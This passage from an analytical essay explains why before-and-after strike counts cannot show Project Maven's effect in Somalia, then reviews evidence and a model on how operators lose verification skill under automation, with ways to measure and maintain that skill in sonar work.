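An organisation without a log may compare results before and after it introduced the software. Counts of American strikes in Somalia show how little this can establish about the software. Project Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, gives the figures that Airwars recorded:

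| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to more strikes and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

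Neither the rise in strikes nor the rise in deaths per strike can be attributed to Maven. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that this replaced a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have caused both increases without any software. The new rules also began about nine months before Maven arrived, so the pre-Maven figures cover two different policies.

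Airwars compiles the counts from official statements, news reports, social media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020), so a change in how closely people reported on the strikes could change the totals. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside the Pentagon can compare strikes with and without it.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. This is a fair reply to claims that it did, but the figures don't establish that it increased harm either. Maven could have raised the number of deaths by helping commanders find more targets, or it could have prevented some mistakes while looser rules caused more.

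A record of each strike would allow a better comparison if it showed whether the software proposed the target, what the reviewers saw, which rules applied and who was later found to have died. Even with such records, Maven could look worse than it was if commanders used it mainly on the harder cases.

A sonar crew can avoid this problem by switching a new display on for a randomly chosen half of its survey lines, so that the weather, the seabed and the operators' experience should affect both halves about equally. A fleet can introduce the display on its ships in random order and compare the ships that have it with those still waiting. Both designs still need ground truth, collected in the same way with and without the display.

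### Keeping the skill to check

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reviews evidence that operators who always work with software may become less able to work without it. In a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors working without AI found the growths they were looking for in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. This is another before-and-after comparison, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed as well as their skill. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was.

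Gan and Gan's model explains why an organisation might let such skill decline even if it bears the full cost of every error. It assumes that evidence from people and software adds up in the same way as in the formula for combined sensitivity, through the squares of their d′ values. When the software already catches nearly every error, an extra hour of training catches few more, so the organisation spends less on practice. It then has less skill in reserve when the software fails. In their simulation, with false alarms held at 5%, the results were:

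| Software | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures follow from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how fast a sonar crew would lose its skill. They also assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful in sonar. When people must keep false alarms below about 2.3%, better software can in some conditions make their skill more valuable instead of less.

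The model's arithmetic for retraining depends on fewer assumptions. Suppose a crew loses 10% of its skill each month, and new training takes four months to have any effect. If the software fails today, the crew must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum, measured by the part of d′ squared that comes from training, to stay above that minimum until the training works. Retraining that starts after the failure would come too late for contacts that appear before it takes effect. The crew could partly compensate by accepting more false alarms. In the simulation, allowing a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5% raised detection from 21.5% to 50.6% for the organisation that had stopped practising.

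A supervisor can measure the reserve by testing operators on contacts of known identity, with and without the software. With 100 targets and 100 harmless objects, the error in an operator's estimated d′ is typically about 0.25. The supervisor can therefore be confident that a fall between two such tests is real only if it is at least about 0.7. Detecting smaller declines requires more images or pooling results across operators.

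The supervisor can use the same tests to measure how well an operator uses the software, by comparing the operator's d′ when aided by the classifier with the ideal d′ for the two combined. A large shortfall may mean that the operator and the classifier make the same mistakes, or that the operator relies on the classifier too much or too little.

Other professions set minimum amounts of practice. American rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must pass an operating test every year and work a set number of shifts each quarter. Those who miss the shifts must complete 40 supervised hours before they return to full duty. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations set similar minimums for unaided checking, based on the detection rate they need rather than on hours worked.

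Sonar operators can get some practice at identifying live contacts themselves if the system hides the classifier's label until they have made a first judgement. But live contacts seldom provide prompt feedback, so operators also need regular sessions with old recordings of contacts whose identities are known. Those sessions should include contacts that the classifier got wrong, since operators will have to recognise such contacts without its help.
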